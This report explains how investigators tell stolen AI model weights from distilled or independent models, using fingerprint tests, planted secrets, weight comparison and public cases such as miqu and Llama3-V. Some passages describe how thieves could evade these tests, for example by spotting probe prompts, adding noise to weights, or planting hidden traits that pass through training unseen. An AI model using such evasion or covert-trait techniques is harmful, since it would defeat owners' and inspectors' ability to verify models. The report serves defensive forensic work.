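In the test, the suspect model answers the best 40 questions four times each, with the four options in a different order each time, giving 160 replies. The score is the share of replies that match those of the owner's model. With Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B as the original, a version retrained to follow instructions matched it on 39 of the 40 questions. A separately trained Qwen model matched it on 10, the number expected from guessing. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

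Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. It detected 87.8 percent of the 98 truly related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. With the same pairs and false-positive rate, the 2024 classifier detected 10.2 percent and the first-token test 19.4 percent. This comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage, because the tester often prepared the fingerprint with plain text and then tested a suspect model that used a chat format. When the researchers used plain text throughout, the best older method reached 81.6 percent, against 89.8 percent for the new one.

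A positive result at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of 0.878 / 0.01, or about 88. It would raise prior odds of 1 to 20 to more than 4 to 1 in favour of some relationship. An owner who screened 200 unrelated products at the same threshold should expect about two false alarms. The researchers measured the 1 percent false positive rate on 672 unrelated pairs, which is too few to establish a rate of one in many thousands. They warn against using the score as the sole basis for an accusation. They also count distilled models as related.

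Another way to avoid false alarms relies on the owner's training records. Developers shuffle their training examples at random, and later examples leave stronger traces in the model than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this effect to test the null hypothesis that the suspect's text is statistically independent of the owner's training run. If the suspect's behaviour correlates with the order of the owner's training examples, chance is a poor explanation, because an independently trained model has no connection with that shuffle. The tester queries the suspect and needs no control models, but the owner must have kept a record of the order.

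### Signatures in the output probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which in Llama 3 has about 128,000 entries. It computes the scores by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, its internal state, by a fixed table of weights:

scores = W × internal state

Because the internal state is so short, the scores always lie in a thin slice of the space of possible combinations of values, and the table W determines which slice. Models with different tables have different slices, so an analyst who can see the suspect's scores can check whether they fall within the slice for the owner's model. Under the null hypothesis that the suspect has a different table, they should not. Pasquini and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Yang and Wu, which compares the slices of two models using 300 random queries.

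The geometry is sound, but the method has not done well in practice. Researchers at Wuhan University compared it with their own test in *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The method gave known descendants of Llama 2 scores between 0.84 and 1.00, where 1 means the closest possible match. It also gave 0.997 to an unrelated Qwen model, so an owner who relied on that result would have accused the wrong company. The method also needs detailed scores from the product, so a thief can defeat it by returning only text, as most commercial products do.

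### Planted secrets

An owner can also hide something in its model and look for it in the suspect. One option is a canary, such as a random string of digits that the owner makes the model memorise. No independently trained model should know the string. The owner can also teach the model preset responses to secret prompts, as Xu and colleagues do in *Instructional Fingerprinting*. This takes a short extra round of training before the model is released, and the owner later sends the secret prompts to any suspect. Under the null hypothesis, the suspect does not contain the secret and will match only by chance.

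Suppose an owner has planted 20 secret prompts and answers, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to any one of them. The probability of exactly three accidental matches is very close to the number of ways of choosing three prompts from 20, multiplied by the chance of matching all three:

(20 × 19 × 18 / 6) × (1/1,000)³ = 1,140 / 1,000,000,000

Chance alone would produce at least one match in about 2 percent of tests, at least two in about one in 5,300, and at least three in about one in a million. Even if retraining left each secret with only a 20 percent chance of still working, a true copy would give three or more matches 79 percent of the time.

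The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental match, which is illustrative. If the real chance is 1 in 100, three or more accidental matches occur about once in 1,000 tests. A tenfold error in the assumption therefore changes the result by a factor of about 1,000, so an owner should measure the rate on many unrelated models before accusing anyone. The calculation also assumes that the matches are independent, which would not be true of 20 variations on one odd question.

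Even a correct calculation accounts only for matches that happen by chance. A model that isn't a copy could also match because an employee leaked the list of secrets, or because the prompts and answers reached its training data from a public website. If the chance of a match arising in one of these ways is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio for copying cannot exceed 1,000, however small the chance of coincidence. Prior odds of 1 to 20 would then rise to at most 50 to 1, whereas considering only coincidence would give tens of thousands to 1.

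*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to plant a mark in a language model. A language model represents the meaning of each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The owner overwrites the lists for eight rare tokens with slightly altered copies of the lists for eight common terms from medicine, finance or law. The marked model then treats each rare token as though it were the matching common term. Planting the mark takes seconds and needs no training. The owner's identity and a private key determine which rare tokens to use, so nobody without the key can easily claim the mark.

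To check a suspect, the owner writes ten sentences for each of the eight common terms and submits each sentence twice, once with the common term and once with the rare token in its place. A pair passes if the swap makes little difference to the reply, as it should in a marked model. On text-generation tasks, 85 to 93 percent of pairs passed in marked models, compared with 3 to 22 percent in unmarked ones. In the task with the most false positives, a marked model would pass about 75 of the 80 pairs and an unmarked one about 17. One pair proves very little, but all 80 together clearly separate marked from unmarked models. Cheng and colleagues worked with specialist models far smaller than frontier models, so the figures may not apply to frontier models.

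All such marks have to be in the model before the thief takes it, because anything the owner adds afterwards changes only the owner's copy. A company that marks its models just before release leaves its internal versions unmarked, and a thief may prefer those because they are newer. An owner could reduce this gap by marking models early in development, and giving each version a different mark would help to show when the theft took place. The owner can extract natural fingerprints, such as characteristic wrong answers, even years after the theft, provided it has kept the version that the thief took.

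A secret prompt may also stop working after it is used, because it stays in the suspect's logs and whoever runs the product can train the model to answer it differently. An owner would be wise to use only some of its secret prompts in a first check and keep the rest for a court or an international inspector.

### Comparing the weights

If the analyst has the suspect's weights and the thief has not altered them, comparing them directly with the original weights is enough to show copying, because separate training runs do not produce the same billions of numbers. Copying is harder to show if the thief has retrained, trimmed or rearranged the weights so that few of the numbers still match.

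Wang and colleagues look for structure that survives such changes. Each layer of a large language model has four tables of weights for attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. The researchers multiply these tables in pairs. A thief can scramble the separate tables without changing what the model does, but the scrambling cancels out in the products. The researchers then apply singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a table into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. Earlier work had found that the strong patterns come from a model's original training and that retraining mostly affects the weak ones, so the test compares the strongest patterns, layer by layer, and gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. It requires both models' weights but doesn't involve querying either model.

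Known descendants of Llama 2 scored between 0.89 and 0.98 in the examples the researchers list. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.06, although one, an older Meta model, scored 0.50. On the full set of 55 pairs, the best version of the test achieved an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines missed relatives and false alarms, and this score corresponds to a single mistake. But the researchers chose the threshold between "related" and "unrelated" that gave the best result on those same pairs, so the test would probably do worse on new pairs. The score also implies that only 17 or 18 of the pairs were unrelated. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 16 percent.

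Although this sample is small, weight comparison has an important advantage over behavioural tests, because distillation is much less likely to explain similar weights than similar behaviour.

### When the copy has changed

A thief is most likely to alter a copied model by training it further, which affects some tests more than others. The equality test is the most fragile, since a few dozen training steps may be enough to make the copy look like a different model. The descent tests allow for retraining. Zhang and colleagues detected 87.8 percent of their 98 related pairs overall, and those pairs included models that developers had tuned for particular subjects, compressed, merged or distilled. Researchers in Wuhan found that two retrained descendants of Llama 2 scored 0.98 and 0.95 in the weight comparison, one of them after extensive further training on mathematics.

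Compression can mean storing each weight with fewer digits or deleting weights that contribute little. The weight comparison still gave 0.97 after the deletion of 70 percent of the weights and some retraining. The planted mark also survived moderate compression, as these figures from Cheng and colleagues show. They are verification scores out of 100 on three classification tasks and three text-generation tasks, and a higher score means a clearer mark:

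| Change to the marked model | Classification tasks | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| No compression or merging | 87–94 | 85–92 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 81–95 | 80–100 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 63–77 | 0 |
| Merged with another model | 50–70 | 55–79 |

The zero is less worrying because storing the weights in 4 bits also ruined these models' ability to generate useful text. Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one, is a greater threat because it substantially reduced the mark's score, while the merged model worked about as well as before in several of the tasks. The weight comparison was less affected by merging, with merged models scoring about 0.98.

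A thief can easily change the system prompt, and any company that launches a product will write its own. This does not affect a comparison of weights, but it can affect tests that rely on replies. Zhang and colleagues tried different system prompts, role-play instructions, added documents and randomness settings, and detected 93.5 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false-positive rate. In the same trial, the classifier detected 11 percent and the first-token test 23 percent. Those low figures partly reflect the mismatch between plain text and chat, but a tester who does not know the product's system prompt should not expect the older methods to be as accurate as they were in the laboratory.

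Deliberate disguise is the least studied problem. Zhang and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect's operator is not trying to evade the test, but a thief who wants to keep the theft secret would try. Pasquini and colleagues found that an operator who recognised two kinds of their prompts and altered the replies could cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half, but switching to other kinds of prompts restored most of it. In trials of removing the mark, the only attack that erased it completely also badly damaged the model. Wang and colleagues found it hard to disguise the pattern in the weights without making the model worse, though they tried this only on a model with about a billion weights. The evidence suggests that a thief would have to make the copy somewhat worse to hide its origin from an analyst who has its weights. Hiding the origin from an analyst who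 can only ask the model questions is probably easier, especially if she uses public ones. An owner can make evasion harder by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

### What a match leaves open

A convincing match shows that the product is related to the owner's model, but not necessarily through stolen weights. If the owner has ever published the model's weights, the product may be a legal copy or a descendant of one. The product may also be a reseller, such as a transfer station, that has no copy and only passes prompts to the owner's service. Its replies would then closely match the original's on every test of behaviour. The owner can check for this by sending the product an unusual phrase and searching the logs of the owner's service for it. If the phrase turns up, the likely offence is unauthorised resale. One missing phrase does not rule out resale, because the reseller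 may have reworded the prompt.

A match is strongest as evidence of theft when the owner has kept the model internal, because the product cannot be running a public download or forwarding prompts to a public service. The main other explanations are then that the owner's planted secrets leaked, if the test relied on them, or that insiders or contractors trained another model on the original's replies. The second is plausible, given the contractors' access to Anthropic's models in April 2026.

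## How can a stolen model be told apart from a distilled one?

When a product behaves like another company's closed model, anyone alleging theft has to show that theft is a more likely explanation than distillation. Distillation can produce the same gain in capability and the same habits, and it requires only accounts with access to the model, whereas theft requires a break-in or a disloyal employee. It is also much better documented, because American companies and agencies have publicly named distillers and given dates and volumes.

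### How the owners found the distillers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's replies without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges, including 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a September threat report, the company accused at least seven Chinese firms. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures as more than 151 million exchanges for operators linked to Alibaba between May and July, more than 23 million for Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

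Anthropic identified the first three companies largely from its own records. It matched IP addresses, request metadata and account infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through the metadata. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In the Alibaba case, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), all the accounts used one fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, so Anthropic could treat more than 3,500 accounts as a single operation. Linking that operation to Alibaba takes further evidence.

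Even the model owner's count depends on how it groups accounts. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic, in an earlier letter to the Senate, had attributed 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between April and June. The September figures cover an overlapping period but show five times the traffic from a seventh as many accounts, so the two reports probably describe different sets of accounts.

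On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the joint advisory with the "industrial-scale" accusation. It covers six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies list the models each company targeted and the abilities it sought. They say the six have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but offer no direct evidence.

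Much of the agencies' case probably comes from the companies. The agencies cite industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and their description of MiniMax switching its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches Anthropic's February post. An analyst should therefore not count the advisory and Anthropic's reports as independent evidence. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists warning signs the agencies want companies to look for, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Normally only a provider can see these signs.

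The agencies went beyond such records when they disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost. They cited the company's own technical report and objected that the figure omits the cost of distilled data. They also say that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1 and V3. But apart from some GPT-4 variants, the models they list as targets came out after the original V3 and R1, so DeepSeek can only have used replies from those models to train later versions.

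There is also evidence of distillation outside the providers' logs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, and some of them describe the practice openly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. An ordinary customer could easily send 5,000 requests, so a distiller with modest aims might never stand out in the providers' logs.

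In these cases, nobody inferred distillation from a finished product. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Logs record who asked for what, but they can't be used to measure how much of the finished model's ability came from the replies. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Moonshot has credited K3's gains to architectural changes and denied that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

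A large distillation campaign is also mild evidence against theft of the targeted model. A company that held Claude's weights could query its own copy without maintaining fake accounts or sending requests that Anthropic could study. But a state agency might hold the weights and not share them with the company, or a careful thief might keep up some visible distillation so that the owner has an explanation for any resemblance.

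### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered a day after the advisory. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*, the ministry calls the accusation baseless and describes distillation as a common, neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It says American developers' own reports reveal extensive distillation of Chinese open models, and it accuses Washington of a double standard. It also objects to security agencies protecting the commercial interests of individual companies, and to the geographical restrictions in American user agreements. The ministry says China will take countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms.

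The agencies concede that distillation is common, and the ministry does not discuss the fraudulent accounts. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials had told their American counterparts at a private meeting in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but had made no concrete commitments.

The common-practice argument matters for detecting stolen weights, whether or not it excuses anybody. The more companies distil, the less surprising it is that a product resembles Claude, so an analyst needs evidence that distillation would not produce.

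### What a student does not pick up

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the replies of a "teacher" model. The student improves mostly in the areas the prompts covered. The February campaigns concentrated on coding, using software tools and reasoning through multi-step tasks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the stage at which developers refine how a model performs specific tasks. Basic abilities come from pretraining, which takes much more computing power. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

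A stolen copy has the original's pretraining, so the owner can test a suspect model on topics that no distiller would pay to ask about, such as obscure facts, minor languages or the contents of little-read documents. A copy should get the same questions right and wrong as the original. A distilled model of similar overall ability should miss different questions, because its developer pretrained it on a different mixture of text. The owner has to compare the answers question by question, since two models can get the same score and miss different things.

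A secret prompt that triggers a planted response distinguishes theft from distillation more clearly. A distiller sees only the replies to its own prompts, and if the secret prompt contains 20 random digits, even 151 million guesses would have about a 1 in 660 billion chance of including it. But if the model occasionally gives the planted response to ordinary customers, a distiller may collect it too, so the owner should search a large sample of everyday replies for it before relying on this test.

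A service can also test positive without theft or distillation if it secretly forwards requests to the owner's model. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted about 300,000 such requests in ten days, spread over 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and says DeepSeek did something similar. An owner whose secret prompt to Kimi was forwarded this way would have got the planted response from its own server. If the suspected company has published its weights, the owner can avoid this problem by testing those instead.

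Distillation through the owner's service can't easily explain why a suspect model shares traits with a model that the owner never released. But an unreleased model usually has much in common with its released relatives, so a model distilled from the public version would resemble both. The owner therefore needs questions that the internal and public models answer differently, such as one that brings out a mistake the owner corrected before release. If the suspect makes that mistake and the public model never did, the suspect's developer had some access to the internal model, whether through stolen weights or through an insider who passed on its replies.

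The structure of the output probabilities should not transfer either, because a student has its own final weight matrix, often of a different size, and training on the teacher's written replies does not require it to reproduce the teacher's matrix. But an owner would need a stricter test than the one that matched Llama 2 to an unrelated Qwen model, and would need to know how often the stricter test gives false positives.

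A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, leaves coarser traces. Each entry in its vocabulary has its own row in the model's tables, so a thief who runs a copied model has to use the original tokeniser or retrain part of the model to fit another. Some entries hardly ever occur in training text, and models may misread them or fail to repeat them. A copy should have trouble with the same entries as the original. Customers can also see how many tokens a product bills them for, so an owner can submit odd strings and check whether the counts match its own. However, an operator could falsify the bill. Matching counts are weak evidence if the owner has published its tokeniser, as OpenAI has, because anyone may adopt it, and stronger evidence if the tokeniser is secret.

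A model's owner could also find evidence that favours distillation over theft by marking its replies. The agencies recommend that companies alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them, for instance by varying the style or the route by which an answer is reached. This is meant to spoil the training data, but the alterations could also serve as a marker. If the owner gave one group of suspect accounts replies with an unusual but harmless habit of reasoning, and a rival's next model had the same habit, the rival probably trained on those replies. A stolen copy would not have the habit, since the alteration was never in the weights. However, some of the suspects will be ordinary customers, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that they get worse answers with no way of knowing it.

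### Traits that pass only between relatives

Some traits pass through distillation without appearing in the text, which would seem to make a distilled model harder to tell apart from a stolen one. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers and trained a second model on the rest, which had no evident connection with owls. After the training, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before.

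The effect was strong when teacher and student began as the same model and generally disappeared when they did not. A student built on a different developer's model learned nothing about owls from the same numbers. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which the researchers report started from the same initial weights.

The paper includes a proof that explains why. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, w. The teacher then moves a small distance ε in some direction t, perhaps towards a love of owls, so its weights become w + εt. Let J be the table that records how each output changes when each weight changes. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about εJt. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction

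student's step = ε × JᵀJt

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The extent to which this step points the same way as the teacher's is

(student's step) · t = ε × |Jt|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, whatever the inputs were. The argument depends on both models having the same J, which they do because they started from the same weights. With different starting weights, their tables differ, and the product is no longer a square and can be positive or negative. The proof covers only one small step, and the evidence that the effect survives longer training comes from the experiments.

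An owner can use this by giving its model a faint preference that shows up only in answers to questions nobody is likely to ask. A stolen copy will have the preference, but a student that started from unrelated weights should not acquire it from millions of replies about code. The preference has to stay out of those replies, since any student can learn what the text openly contains. If the suspect does have it, the most likely reason is that it shares starting weights with the owner's model. There could still be a lawful explanation if the owner has published a model that started from the same weights.

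The owner could use the same effect to test ancestry directly if the suspect's maker sells retraining as a service. The owner would pay to train the suspect on number sequences from a model with a hidden trait, then check whether the suspect had acquired the trait. Cloud and colleagues ran many of their experiments through OpenAI's retraining service without seeing the weights, so the test is practical, though nobody appears to have tried it on a disputed model.

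### Evidence against explanations

The table compares four explanations for a product that resembles a closed model. It assumes that a student starts from weights unrelated to the original's and that the owner's tokeniser is secret.

| Evidence | Stolen copy runs the product | Product distilled through the owner's service | Product distilled from a stolen copy | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
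| Large gain in capability | Expected | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Original's style, or its name | Expected | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Matches the original only on commercially valuable tasks | Very unlikely | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Same gaps in obscure knowledge | Expected | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Planted response to a secret prompt | Expected | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
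| Traits found only in an unreleased model, if that is the one stolen | Expected | Very unlikely | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Same structure in output probabilities | Expected | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Same faults with rare tokens | Expected | Very unlikely | Possible | Very unlikely |
| Hidden trait absent from ordinary replies | Expected | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
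| Habit planted in replies to suspected distillers | Very unlikely | Possible | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Although it is very unlikely, a distilled model could still have a matching trait, because secrets leak and insiders copy replies. Heavy retraining can remove traits that a stolen copy would otherwise have, so a missing trait is weaker evidence against theft than a matching trait is for it.

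### A stolen model used only as a teacher

The distinction is hard to draw when a thief uses the stolen copy only to train its own model. Comparing the two models' weights would correctly show no copying, and behavioural tests would show that the models are related, as they do for any distilled model.

Generating training data with a stolen model is cheap. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which would come to 151 billion tokens at an assumed 1,000 tokens each. At RAND's 2024 ceiling of half a cent per thousand tokens, a thief could generate that much text for about $755,000. The thief would need no fake accounts, and the owner could neither limit the requests nor tamper with the replies. A stolen copy also supplies the probability of every possible next token, which gives a student model more information than the single token a customer sees.

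An owner who suspects that a product was distilled from a stolen copy could check its own logs for the traffic that distillation through its service would have left. If a product has obviously learned from Claude and Anthropic's logs contain no campaign by its maker, the distillation may have happened outside Anthropic's service. But distillers disguise their traffic. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some traffic also reaches the models through other companies' cloud platforms. Suppose the chance of finding no campaign is 30 percent if the product learned through the service and 95 percent if it learned from a stolen copy (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then about 3, which moves prior odds of 1 to 20 for a stolen copy only to about 1 to 6.

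The student model's capabilities may be more revealing, especially if the service's safeguards would have blocked attempts to distill them. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu first tried to extract the cyber capabilities of Fable, gave up because the defences were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. If a later Zhipu model attacked software in Fable's particular way, distillation through the service would be a poor explanation, whereas a thief could have stripped the safety training from a stolen copy and asked it anything.

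Hidden reasoning could become evidence of the same kind. For now it is weak evidence, since Anthropic says that Alibaba and Moonshot both found ways to extract Claude's reasoning through the service. But Anthropic has been closing these routes. It says that editing the conversation around a record of Claude's reasoning is a common distillation technique, and no API account can do this on Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. As fewer routes remain, distillation becomes a less plausible explanation for a model that reproduces Claude's hidden reasoning.

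The timing of a rival's progress can also help tell the two apart. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to Anthropic's newest model within a day of its release. A thief can't follow new releases this way, because a stolen file stays as it was when it was taken. A model that keeps picking up the habits of each new public release is therefore probably being distilled through the service. There is more reason to suspect theft if a model keeps improving after the owner has blocked distillation. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Those safeguards would have mattered less to a company with a good stolen model to learn from, so the delay is slight evidence that Z.ai has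 none. The new limits on overseas computing don't help distinguish the two, because they slow any company that has to train a large model, whatever it trains on.

If all this fails, the best remaining evidence is in the suspect's training data, which only an inspector, a court or a defector is likely to obtain. The owner could measure the probability its model assigns to the text, but a high probability would show only that the model wrote it, which would also be true of a distiller's data. The format of the data may be more informative. If the owner's service returns only text and the files contain the model's full list of probabilities for each token, the suspect must have had a copy of the weights or access to the owner's internal systems.

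## How quickly have disguised AI models been recognised?

Outsiders have usually questioned a disguised model's origin within four days of its release when they could download it or send it prompts. Some cases were settled within days, but two accusations have been unresolved for more than a year. The public cases since January 2024 include a leak, a copy released without credit, reuse that the original developer had approved, and several unproven accusations. None of these cases involves theft by a state.

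### A leaked model: miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The same day, an anonymous user linked to them on the message board 4chan. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes the first clue, which was that the download page gave the same prompt format as the models of the French company Mistral.

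The model also did surprisingly well in early tests. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and trailed only GPT-4 on one benchmark. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, publicly wondered whether the name miqu stood for "Mistral quantized" (quantisation is a form of compression). By 30 January, according to Dataconomy (2024), a user had noticed that miqu phrased its answers in Russian exactly like Mistral Medium, a model that Mistral offered only as a service.

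On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended speculation about the model's origin by posting that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 (TechBriefly, 2024). He commented on the download page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that the files be removed.

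Users had already traced the model to Mistral from its format and phrasing without needing the watermark, though the watermark may have helped Mistral work out which customer's copy had leaked. Miqu is the only one of these cases in which weights leaked against the owner's wishes, but the leaker wanted people to download the files and hardly disguised them. If the employee had only run the copy privately, nobody would have had Russian answers to compare.

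### A copy without credit: Llama3-V

On 29 May 2024, Stanford undergraduates Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, with Mustafa Aljadery, released Llama3-V, a model that reads images as well as text. The team claimed that it cost less than $500 to train and performed about as well as GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*.

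On 2 June a GitHub user, pzc163, posted a long list of similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese start-up ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University had released in May. The two models had the same structure, configuration file and tokeniser, and the tokeniser included special symbols that ModelBest had only just defined. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) adds that the students' code was very similar, with some variables renamed.

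All this pointed to copied design and code, which a team can reuse while still training its own weights. The evidence about the weights came from ModelBest. Its researchers had spent months scanning and labelling characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts from the Warring States period more than 2,000 years ago, and had trained MiniCPM to read them. They had never published the data, yet Llama3-V could read the characters too and made the same mistakes. The slips worked as an unintended canary, because a team training its own model could not have had the data.

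The MiniCPM team also reported on Hugging Face that Llama3-V ran correctly on MiniCPM's code once they had renamed the parameters, and that it shared a second unannounced feature with MiniCPM. They tentatively suggested that the weights looked like MiniCPM's with random noise added. If so, the noise had disguised the weights without removing the model's ability to read bamboo slips.

Sharma and Garg apologised on X on 3 June and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). An AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024) puts the apology a day later. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the team hid its model after people began asking questions. The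 students had passed off a public model as their own rather than stolen a secret file, since anyone could download MiniCPM.

### Permitted reuse: Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 to more than a million daily users. A developer discovered within hours that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model, according to the investor Tunguz. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users had spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation.

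In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces and dates 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor executive Lee Robinson had confirmed the connection by 21 March. He said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 and that the rest was Cursor's own training.

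An analyst who knew nothing about Kimi might have wondered whose weights Cursor was using when Composer 2 came out. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives its score on Cursor's own coding benchmark as 61.3, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2. Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, which it had obtained legitimately but had not mentioned. It used Kimi K2.5 again for the next version, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

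### Accusations that remain unproven

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, an American entrepreneur, released Reflection 70B, which he called "the world's top open-source model". He said he had made it from Meta's Llama 3.1 with training data generated by Glaive, a start-up. It later emerged that he had invested in Glaive. OODA Loop's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024) notes that the model fell short of his claims in every later independent test. Users who examined the published weights thought they looked more like the older Llama 3 than Llama 3.1, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*.

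Shumer blamed a faulty upload and offered access to a hosted version. Users then posted screenshots that they said showed the service passing their requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The essay *Reflection 70B* describes later screenshots that supposedly showed it switching between Claude, GPT-4o and a Llama model. On 8 September an X user called Shin Megami Boson publicly accused Shumer of fraud. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* dates his next public statement to 10 September, when he apologised for getting ahead of himself but did not explain what had gone wrong.

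In a later post-mortem, Glaive's founder, Chaudhary, conceded that some of the odd behaviour was reproducible but denied that the service had used Claude or filtered words out of its replies, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*. He also said that the service had run on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to them. Users could not check these claims. Anthropic was better placed to check whether the service had used Claude, since forwarded requests would have passed through its own systems.

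Two years later, Anthropic made such an accusation against DeepSeek and Moonshot. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) relays a report that China's internet regulator questioned executives from several Chinese laboratories and then narrowed its inquiry to those two. The inquiry does not establish that the accusation is true, but a regulator, unlike Reflection's users, can demand a company's server records.

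Huawei published Pangu Pro, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen-2.5 14B. The author, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica (Zhang, 2025), had compared how the attention weights were distributed in the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. The author also pointed to a notice left in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

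Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was not the product of "incremental training" on another manufacturer's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when using other developers' open-source code. Using such code would explain the copyright notice, because a team can train its own weights with Qwen's code.

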